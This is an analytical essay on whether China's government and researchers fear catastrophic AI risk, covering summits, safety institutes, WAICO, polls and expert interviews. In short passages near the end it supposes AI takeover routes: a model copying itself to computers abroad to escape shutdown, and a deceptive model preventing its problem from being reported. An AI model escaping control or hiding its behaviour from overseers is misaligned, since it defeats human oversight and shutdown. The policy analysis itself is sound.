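Britain organised the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and made the dangers of frontier AI its main subject. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that Britain's decision to invite China caused considerable controversy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries, and so accepted that the most advanced models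 could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Those who think China wants to reduce the risk can point out that Beijing joined a meeting about catastrophe whose agenda Britain had set. Those who think it wants influence can answer that a rising power rarely declines to join a new forum at its founding, and that Beijing had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative only weeks earlier. Signing the declaration fits both views because it required no change at home.

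At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective action. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, though 01.AI and MiniMax joined in 2025. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier models. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

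China again signed the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. More than 60 countries and organisations endorsed it, but the United States and Britain did not. China had sent a vice minister to Bletchley, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that it sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, to Paris as Xi's special representative. The statement mostly promoted AI development, and Concordia thought the summit failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those from Bletchley and Seoul.

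China sent a more senior official as the summits' subject moved away from catastrophe, which supports the view that it mainly wanted influence. But DeepSeek had impressed the world with its R1 model a few weeks earlier, so China would have had more reason to send someone important whatever its views on risk. Chinese leaders were also still talking about risk. In January Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked AI competition was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected danger. Concordia notes that top officials rarely use the phrase, and that when they used it about finance, the government tended to act as well.

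The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. TIME described China as "all but absent" and called it India's strategic adversary. That rivalry is probably enough to explain China's near-absence. China still endorsed the declaration, as did the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The declaration contained no concrete commitments. Its seven themes were mostly about access, skills and growth, and trustworthy AI shared one of them with energy efficiency, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

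| Summit | Main subject of the governments' statement | Did China sign? | Did the United States sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, including thresholds for severe risks | No | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | Mostly development | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Mostly access and growth | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul summit is the hardest to reconcile with the view that fear of catastrophe drives Chinese diplomacy, because the ministers there were proposing to define the same dangers that China's regulator now warns about. A government could worry about those dangers and still object to American allies drafting the definitions, but it would then be giving priority to its say over the rules. The American record is no more consistent. A Chinese analyst could conclude from the Paris summit that Washington had stopped caring about AI safety,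 especially since Vice President JD Vance said there that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

### The institute network

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at Bletchley. A year later, in November 2024, institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Commission.

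In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Their work has also become more technical. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul they presented their first joint guidance, which advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the membership had not changed and that China was still not a member.

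China's absence from the network is weak evidence that its government isn't worried about dangerous models, even though a worried government should want to learn how to test them. China had no national institute when the network began. By the time it had one, in February 2025, the United States held the chair, and members of Congress were proposing to restrict AI research with China. By June, the United States had also put the Beijing Academy of AI, which helped found the Chinese institute, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Singer and colleagues found that American officials worried that technical cooperation would help China improve abilities with military uses.

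China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes is weak evidence of how seriously it takes catastrophic risk, because its rival chairs the network and would probably not let it join. India set up an institute at about the same time as China and isn't a member either, so the network may simply not have grown. An application from Beijing, or an invitation that Beijing turned down, would be much stronger evidence.

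Chinese organisations have worked with individual network members. Singapore and the Beijing Academy of AI carried out joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, as chair of the Chinese standards group on AI safety, suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Mutual recognition could spread good testing, but it could also let Chinese companies sell abroad based on tests done in China. Beijing could show which it intended by letting foreign institutes repeat the Chinese tests.

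### A Chinese institute built for foreign contact

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT, the think tank that rated loss of control a medium-low priority. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented the association as China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes and said it had government support. It is unclear which part of the government she meant.

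Singer and colleagues published the first full account of CnAISDA in June 2025, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They concluded that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It also advised the government, but it showed few signs of testing models itself, although several of its members did. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website appeared to exist only in English. The organisation's Chinese name put development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

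CnAISDA is the kind of organisation one would expect if Beijing mainly wanted a seat in global AI discussions. The Carnegie authors largely agree, and think the government backed it mostly for that reason. They judge the people involved differently. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, had warned about catastrophic risks well before CnAISDA existed, and the association gave them a more official platform.

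CnAISDA's network structure is weaker evidence of a lack of interest than it looks, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies. France and India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced theirs in January 2025, but CnAISDA's founders did. In a document they shared at the launch, they asked for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for ways to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. Ministers meeting in Seoul nine months earlier had agreed to work on such thresholds, but China did not join that agreement.

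The request about dangerous models fits badly with China's interest in open release. In an article about the launch, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously China's leaders engaged with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, and by whether concrete commitments followed.

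### The World AI Conference

China has held the conference in Shanghai for years, but AI Frontiers notes that it was almost entirely domestic until 2025. That July, Premier Li Qiang opened it and China released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI, in its *Special Edition*, found the plan's safety proposals detailed but was unsure how they would be carried out. By the Carnegie test, China's leaders gave AI safety a prominent place but made no commitment.

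In July 2026 Xi attended for the first time and gave the speech that Kyle Chan reads as a sign of growing concern. His attendance shows that AI diplomacy had become a personal priority. It is much weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because he also came to announce an organisation that deals mostly with other issues.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. Li proposed it in 2025 with few details, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Serbia. No member of the G7 or the EU joined, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out. More countries signed later, including Iran and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign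 Representatives* (2026). Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by November, when China ratified the agreement.

The case that WAICO is meant to reduce risk rests mostly on its stated aims. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that, under the founding agreement, the body is supposed to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that every nation needed a seat at the table. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join shortly before Trump's November visit to Shenzhen. But the invitation was easy to make, since the United States would have been joining late, and China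 had designed the body, which is based in Shanghai.

The influence view has better evidence. WAICO's mandate covers training, technical standards, compatibility between systems, open-source software and coordination with the UN, according to India's World. WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. This work may well be useful, but none of it would stop a frontier model from escaping its developers' control. Hardly any member apart from China builds such models, so WAICO could do little about that danger unless China accepted limits on its own companies.

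Western analysts disagree about what kind of influence Beijing wants. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a strategy of winning over developing countries and using their support to set international rules. It adds that, for China, "human control" of AI effectively means control by Party bodies. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expected Beijing to agree positions inside WAICO and then take them to the UN. He also wrote, two months before the signing, that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. Many now have, though signing up for training and cheap technology doesn't commit a country to Chinese views on state control.

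In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová doubts that rule-making is the best place to start. She sees the organization (WAICO) mostly as a way to group projects China was already running with individual countries, and thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure members adopt than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety through stricter testing. Some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and many developing countries use them, so those countries would benefit directly.

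At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for a department on AI ethics and for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If other members want the same, they will probably push the organization towards sharing AI. China could still use its position as founder to ask for a common test of dangerous abilities, beginning with Chinese models. But China has a strong commercial reason to avoid such a test, because it might delay the open releases that make Chinese models attractive.

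### The United Nations

China prefers to discuss AI at the UN, where every country has a vote in the General Assembly and developing countries are the majority. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that Basu describes as connecting AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries obtain AI and the skills to use and govern it. Basu says the group includes eighty countries and UN entities.

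In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to summarise the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. China's support for UN processes could reflect a belief that a worldwide danger needs worldwide rules. Ding made this case at Davos, citing the UN's past role in governing nuclear and biological technology. But Basu thinks Beijing favours the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation.

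Neither new body can inspect a laboratory or stop a model, so China gives up very little by supporting them. The panel might still usefully test Chinese intentions. If its experts reported that open-weight models above some level of ability were too dangerous to release, Beijing would have to choose between following the UN's scientific advice and keeping one of China's main sources of influence.

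CnAISDA is a partial exception to China's preference for the UN. Its founders wanted the UN to be the central platform, but they also wanted safety institutes to work together directly. Singer and colleagues saw this as a sign that China would discuss frontier AI outside the UN, where it could not count on a friendly majority. Such contacts would have been more useful to a government that wanted to know what American and British testers were finding, whether because it feared AI or because it wanted to catch up, than to one that only wanted followers.

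### What the scientists agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further than their governments. In May 2023 Chinese academics and business leaders joined foreign colleagues in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Oxford and called for coordinated action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development". The meeting became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao helps to convene.

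At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to support safety institutes, prepare for emergencies, require assurance that advanced systems are safe, and fund independent research on verification.

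Some of these ideas reached Chinese institutions. Researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, cited the Venice meeting when they explained the first AI Safety Governance Framework in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. CnAISDA called for agreement on "risks and red lines" in its launch document. In February 2025, China's revised emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Two months later, the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems.

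The scientists may not have caused all of this. The Party had already called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, two months before Venice, in the same part of the document as pandemics and cybersecurity. Chinese officials also had plenty of experience with emergency plans. The clearest link is Xue, who has signed two of the IDAIS statements, so at least one government adviser who agreed with the foreign scientists could make their case inside government.

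Verification has made the least progress. The institute network's guidance explains how to run a good test, which is a different problem from checking whether a rival government is keeping its commitments.

Singer and colleagues argue that safety ideas can spread between countries without a treaty, as each country adapts them to its own interests. They cite a pledge by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul commitments. CAICT pointed the companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as models and asked them to report their progress by March. Many more Chinese companies signed this pledge than the Seoul one, but Concordia found that it put less emphasis on defining the level of risk at which a company has to act.

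## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork

Official texts, rules and summits reveal little about what people in China think when they are not speaking for an institution. To find out, pollsters have surveyed the public, and foreign reporters and researchers have talked to engineers and scientists.

### What the public says

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most useful recent survey. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral. The table gives the average ratings for four of the countries.

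| Statement | China | Taiwan | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably cause widespread unemployment | 4.67 | 5.29 | 4.49 | 5.23 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.20 | 5.11 | 5.05 | 5.27 |
| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | 4.89 | 5.33 | 5.03 | 5.59 |
| AI will help humanity deal with existential threats | 5.14 | 5.03 | 4.15 | 4.44 |
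| Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 5.49 | 5.71 | 6.17 | 6.05 |

Chinese respondents were the least worried of the nine publics about losing control over their lives, and only Italians were less worried about a threat to humanity's existence. The gaps between China and the United States are much too large to be sampling error. But the Chinese average on the existential threat was still above neutral, and higher than the Chinese average on any of the other three risks in the survey.

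The statement about losing control is vague. Someone might agree with it because an algorithm decides who gets a loan, without imagining a machine that nobody can switch off. None of these public polls included a question about loss of control in that stricter sense. The statement about life and death comes close, but it concerns whether people should keep control, not whether they might lose it.

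A second survey tested what people would give up for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. They showed respondents pairs of invented regulations, some meant to protect people from harm and others to promote innovation, and asked which they preferred. Across the seven countries, people chose the protective ones more often, by about 12 percentage points. People in China also chose them more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

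Chinese respondents were nevertheless among the strongest supporters of regulating AI. They wanted the government rather than companies to write the rules, and preferred national rules to international ones. The questions were about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so the answers don't show how Chinese people would weigh innovation against a small chance of catastrophe.

An older survey, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), did ask about extinction. It polled 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities in April 2024. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. A six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems was supported by 35 percent and opposed by 43 percent. About 60 percent of Americans had supported such a pause in a YouGov poll a year earlier.

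The students also ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last in a nearly identical question, so the ranking is not distinctively Chinese. Although the students were less worried about the danger than Americans were, 61 percent doubted that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

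### From optimism to official unconcern

Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents, but less than 45 percent of Americans, think AI does more good than harm. Western commentators can use this simple result against China more easily than any other poll finding. The usual inference is that a country so pleased with AI can't be very afraid of it, that its government probably shares this optimism, and that official warnings must therefore be for show.

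Optimism and fear are compatible, though. The Chinese respondents in the Ipsos survey had the highest hopes for AI of the nine publics, yet they still leaned towards thinking that it could threaten humanity. Qian argues that apparent enthusiasm may even be a form of fear. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and she thinks this taught people that adapting was the only permissible response to disruption. A worker who rushes to learn AI because he is afraid of losing his job would look like an enthusiast in a poll. But her argument is about jobs, and is not evidence that Chinese people secretly fear runaway machines.

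The samples may also mislead. Ipsos recruited its respondents from an online panel, which misses people who rarely use the internet. In its Chinese sample, 6.4 percent had a master's degree or higher, almost certainly a larger share than among all Chinese adults. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs cared less about putting safety before innovation. If that holds within China, online polls make the country look less cautious than it is. But a sample of educated city-dwellers may be better than a representative one for guessing what officials think, because most officials are educated city-dwellers too.

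Some respondents may give the answers they think the state wants. Chinese participants in the Ipsos survey rated their own country's responsibility in world affairs at 6.17 out of 7, while Americans gave theirs 4.64. The high Chinese rating could reflect patriotism or caution, and the survey can't separate the two. A cautious person would probably praise AI, since the government promotes it. But the students at Peking and Tsinghua named surveillance as their biggest worry about AI, which is not a safe answer in China. They took the survey on platforms open only to students of each university, and may have felt freer to speak than people on a commercial panel.

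The weakest step in the inference is the last, from public opinion to the government's views. The American public is among the most safety-minded in the seven-country experiment, yet Lundgren and Tallberg judge that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, is the worst match for what citizens want. If opinion predicts policy this poorly in a country with elections, it is unlikely to predict it better in a country without them. In China, policy may also shape opinion, since people hear about AI largely from media that the Party controls. Polls are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, but better evidence that those leaders face little public pressure to slow down.

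### What engineers told reporters

People who build AI know more about it than the public, and some of them influence the companies that would have to slow down. In a report carried by Mint, The Wall Street Journal spoke to engineers at leading Chinese laboratories in September 2026. Some said the technology was still so immature that an existential threat seemed distant, and researchers pointed out that they trailed American laboratories by months or more. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) describes developers who dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy.

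Zilan Qian gave the Journal two explanations for the calm. The first, close to Eric Xu's point about the lag, was that staff at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour, in which case alarm should spread in China as its models improve. The second was that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating how their work affects society. If so, they could build equally dangerous models and still not look for the danger, especially as China has so few jobs for people who would.

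Not everyone in the laboratories treats the danger as distant. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. Because he was speaking to his own staff, he had less reason to tailor his words to Washington than an engineer talking to an American newspaper would. He seems to take both the technology and its risks seriously, though the safety money was still a promise.

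### What researchers say to each other

Conversations among Chinese researchers avoid some of the problems of an interview with a foreigner. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the public statements of three prominent scientists and notes that most were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. According to the newsletter, such statements are very unlikely to be a trick to reassure foreigners, but some scientists may talk about safety to look like members of a global class of visionaries.

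Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could reliably control neural networks. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but later said that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. These statements undercut the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken's suspicion, voiced to Congress in 2025, that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks. They don't show that the conversation changes what the laboratories do, and Logogram points out that Huang's own academy has produced little safety research.

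Researchers also speak more freely about their own work. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, published a blog post about AI soon overtaking him. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his best work within six months to a year. He kept going because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and he described the competition as a cruel arms race in which everyone seemed fixated on destroying themselves.

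Liu most feared that a few companies would control the most advanced AI while everyone else made do with weak versions. He compared Anthropic's winning to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. This is the race argument from the Chinese side. He thinks the technology is dangerous and concludes that his company must not let an American rival have it first. He broke off a remark about communism, saying he was worried about the censors. The post is one man's view, but readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported it.

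There is less evidence from larger groups of researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers around the world gave a median estimate of 5 percent for an outcome like human extinction, or 10 percent on one version of the question. That figure does not show whether researchers in China are more or less worried than others. The Center for Long-Term AI surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields, and 76 percent thought that "strong AI", which covers both AGI and superintelligence, was achievable. Most did not expect it before 2050, but they answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed and may now expect it sooner.

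### Where Thompson's specialists disagreed

Derek Thompson spent two weeks in September 2026 calling and emailing a dozen specialists on China and AI. Their disagreement starts with how much AGI matters in China. Matt Sheehan told him that Americans fit every new development into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders have not been drawn to the conclusion that it is. Martin Chorzempa described companies that are already aiming for AGI and self-improvement. Both could be right, because Sheehan was talking about politicians and Chorzempa about firms. Any real disagreement between them would be over whether the politicians will come to think like the firms. Thompson observes that experts who once insisted China wasn't pursuing AGI have become less certain.

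Sheehan also agreed with part of the case for racing, that America and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be safer if both slowed down but each has a reason to keep going. But he doubted that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage over America, an idea he said nuclear-security specialists find very hard to accept. How much a Chinese leader would have to fear AI before slowing down depends partly on whether superintelligence would give that advantage.

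Culture is another point of dispute. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, told Thompson that people who build AI in the West were deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when young. Liang Fang, who heads AI safety at Concordia, told the New York Times that a traditional Chinese belief in the unity of heaven and humanity makes AI seem like something to coexist with, according to Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), a Russian summary of the interviews. Logogram disagrees, pointing out that Chinese researchers have read the science fiction too and that many younger ones follow the Western debate online.

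The Ipsos results also count against a purely cultural explanation. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural tradition, but Taiwanese respondents were nearly as worried as Americans about losing control over their lives. Politics, media and economic experience probably explain more of the difference than philosophy does.

### How access, translation and informants tilt the picture

Fieldwork can uncover reasons that official documents usually leave out, such as the engineers' belief that the danger is still far off. An interviewer can also ask follow-up questions or notice that a subject makes people uncomfortable.

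Companies decide whom to let in, however, and usually want something in return. In May 2026, a group of American and British AI experts spent nine days visiting DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other companies. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by one of the visitors, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. A Chinese newspaper quoted a source from the trip who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. A company that hopes to sell to cautious Western customers may exaggerate its concern for safety, while engineers who talk to an American reporter days after the Foreign Ministry has called the warnings "fearmongering" may understate theirs.

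Translation can make people seem more or less concerned about AI risk than they are. At a meeting of Chinese AI leaders in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that people in China still preferred to work on "safer problems", according to ChinaTalk's English version, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He was complaining that researchers favoured work that others had already proven would succeed, not talking about AI safety. Wording also differed between versions of the Ipsos questionnaire. The German version asked whether unchecked AI *will* threaten humanity's existence, while the Chinese and English versions asked whether it *could*, so the small gap between Germany and China on that question means very little.

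Editing also affects how readers understand an interview. Thompson placed Sheehan's comments under a heading that described AI as one of many technologies China is betting on, alongside cars and energy, but Sheehan said AI was "far and away the technology they care the most about". A reader who skimmed the headings would think China cares less about AI than Sheehan said it does.

The choice of informants may matter most, because few people inside China both understand frontier AI risk and talk regularly to foreigners. Many of them work at Concordia. Its staff spoke to CNA, CBS News and the New York Times, and it also produced the best-known count of Chinese safety papers. All four sources therefore come from one organisation, whose work depends on dialogue between China and the West on AI safety, but a Western reader who finds them in different places could take them for independent evidence.

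## Whether a party that prizes control fears uncontrollable AI

Hardly any outsiders can interview the Communist Party's leaders, so some Westerners try to predict its behaviour from the kind of organisation it is. They agree that it wants above all to stay in power, but some conclude that it will be unusually careful with AI, while others expect it to cause the worst accident.

### The argument from control

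The hopeful argument is that the Party will be warier of uncontrolled AI than a democratic government or a private company would be, because the Party puts its hold on power before everything else and such AI would threaten that hold.

In November 2024, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the competition to build AGI a "suicide race", saying that whoever built it first would lose control of it. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) reports that he asked why Chinese leaders, who "like their power", would let a company build something that would take it away. In a CNBC interview reprinted in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he added that China would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist.

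Tegmark supported this with a story in which Elon Musk warned Chinese officials in early 2023 that a superintelligence, not the Party, would end up controlling China. In Tegmark's account, some of the officials reacted strongly, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. Musk's own account is milder. In *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country*, Tangermann quotes Musk as saying in July 2023 that the warning "did resonate".

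The dates make it doubtful that Musk prompted the rules. He visited China at the end of May 2023, and the journalist Anna Edgerton linked the warning to that trip. But a timeline by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, shows that the internet regulator had already published its draft rules on generative AI in April. The draft built on earlier rules about synthetic content and was mainly about what appeared online. Musk also admitted having "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a factory. The story suggests that some officials listened to him, but it is poor evidence that they changed policy as a result.

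The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* similarly suggested that a totalitarian government would be more likely than a company such as Google to keep a superintelligence locked up. It also raised the question of why something so intelligent could not escape.

Geoffrey Hinton's version of the argument doesn't rely on anything specific to the Party. He says in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that all countries want to prevent AI from taking over, and any that found a good method would happily share it. Tegmark and Musk partly agree. Tegmark thinks the American government also wants to keep its power, and Musk said that "no government" wants a superintelligence to unseat it. If they are right, the Party has a motive for caution, but so does every other government. The argument's third step, that the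 Party will be warier than democracies, needs separate evidence.

California's elected legislature put loss of control over AI into binding law before Beijing did, which is evidence against the idea that a party that prizes control will fear uncontrollable AI. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer explains that California requires AI companies to plan for the possibility that a system could exceed human control or kill large numbers of people. Chinese companies face more regulation overall, but he says it focuses on information control and data protection.

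### Whose control?

Few people dispute that the Party puts its own power first. It is harder to say what the Party means by "uncontrollable", because an AI could be outside the Party's control but still under someone else's. Chen Yixin's essay, for example, is mostly about AI in the wrong hands, and Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

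A ruler may also welcome AI that he controls, even if he would fear it in a dissident's hands. When Musk told two American congressmen about his trip, the Republican Mike Gallagher replied that Party leaders would use AI as an "instrument for total tech totalitarian control". *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that with superintelligence, everyone might know the Party could not be overthrown, because tiny drones could disable anyone who tried. The essay considers whether leaders who felt so secure might allow more free speech, but notes that firmly entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed.

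The Party's desire for power therefore gives it strong reason both to fear a superintelligence it can't control and to want one that obeys it. Which matters more depends on how likely its leaders think they are to lose control. A leader who put the chance at one in a hundred might take the risk for the sake of permanent rule, while one who put it at one in three probably wouldn't. Tegmark assumes that Chinese leaders will come to share his estimate of the risk, but that doesn't follow from their desire for power.

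The fear of dissent and the fear of runaway AI overlap when a chatbot departs from the Party line, because it has, in a small way, stopped doing what its makers wanted. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* quotes a Wall Street Journal report saying Beijing worries that chatbots' ability to "think for themselves" could lead people to question Party rule. Research that made models reliably loyal might also help people control more dangerous systems. But a company can usually satisfy the content rules by filtering data and blocking topics, and a model that gives the approved answer about Taiwan may still deceive its engineers about something else.

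### Confidence in the off switch

The second step can fail even if Chinese leaders care only about power, because they may not believe that an AI could escape their control. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo carried in The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. The technology journalist Afra Wang told the newspaper that the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones. She asked how anyone could convince the Party that something living in a computer was a threat. Kuo also cites the pandemic, when the state locked down cities and controlled the movements of hundreds of millions of people.

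This confidence has some basis, since Chinese officials could probably shut down a data centre with less legal argument than American officials. But they can only do so in China, and a model could copy itself to computers abroad. Somebody also has to notice the problem and report it, which a deceptive model might try to prevent. And the more hospitals, factories and ministries rely on AI, the more damage a shutdown would do.

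Not everyone in the government seems to share the confidence, either. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers.

Kendra Schaefer told CNBC in 2024 that she "would not count on China" to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while building rules to limit what the technology could do at home. The Party did keep most of the internet's economic benefits while censoring it heavily. The comparison may not hold for advanced AI, because the internet had no goals of its own, so the state only had to police its users. Even so, a Chinese leader who remembers how wrong foreigners were about the internet has an obvious reason to ignore their views on AI.

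### The fear of falling behind

Losing a technological race could also threaten the Party's hold on power. The Party presents itself as the force that ended a century of foreign humiliation. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The Party's leaders could believe that runaway AI is dangerous and still judge American dominance to be the more immediate threat to their rule.

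Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, sees this attitude in China's response to AlphaGo. After the program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017, he writes, the leadership saw the future as something to seize, and within two months the government had published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The episode is good evidence of how Chinese leaders respond to a foreign lead, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to an AI that disobeyed them, because a Go program poses no threat to their rule.

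China's leaders also accept some political risk from AI for the sake of growth. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI and related technologies could displace about 26 percent of existing Chinese jobs over two decades. It argues that this would threaten the implicit bargain between the Party and the public. Beijing has set ambitious adoption targets anyway, which suggests that the Party does not put short-term stability above everything else.

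### The case that the regime makes accidents likelier

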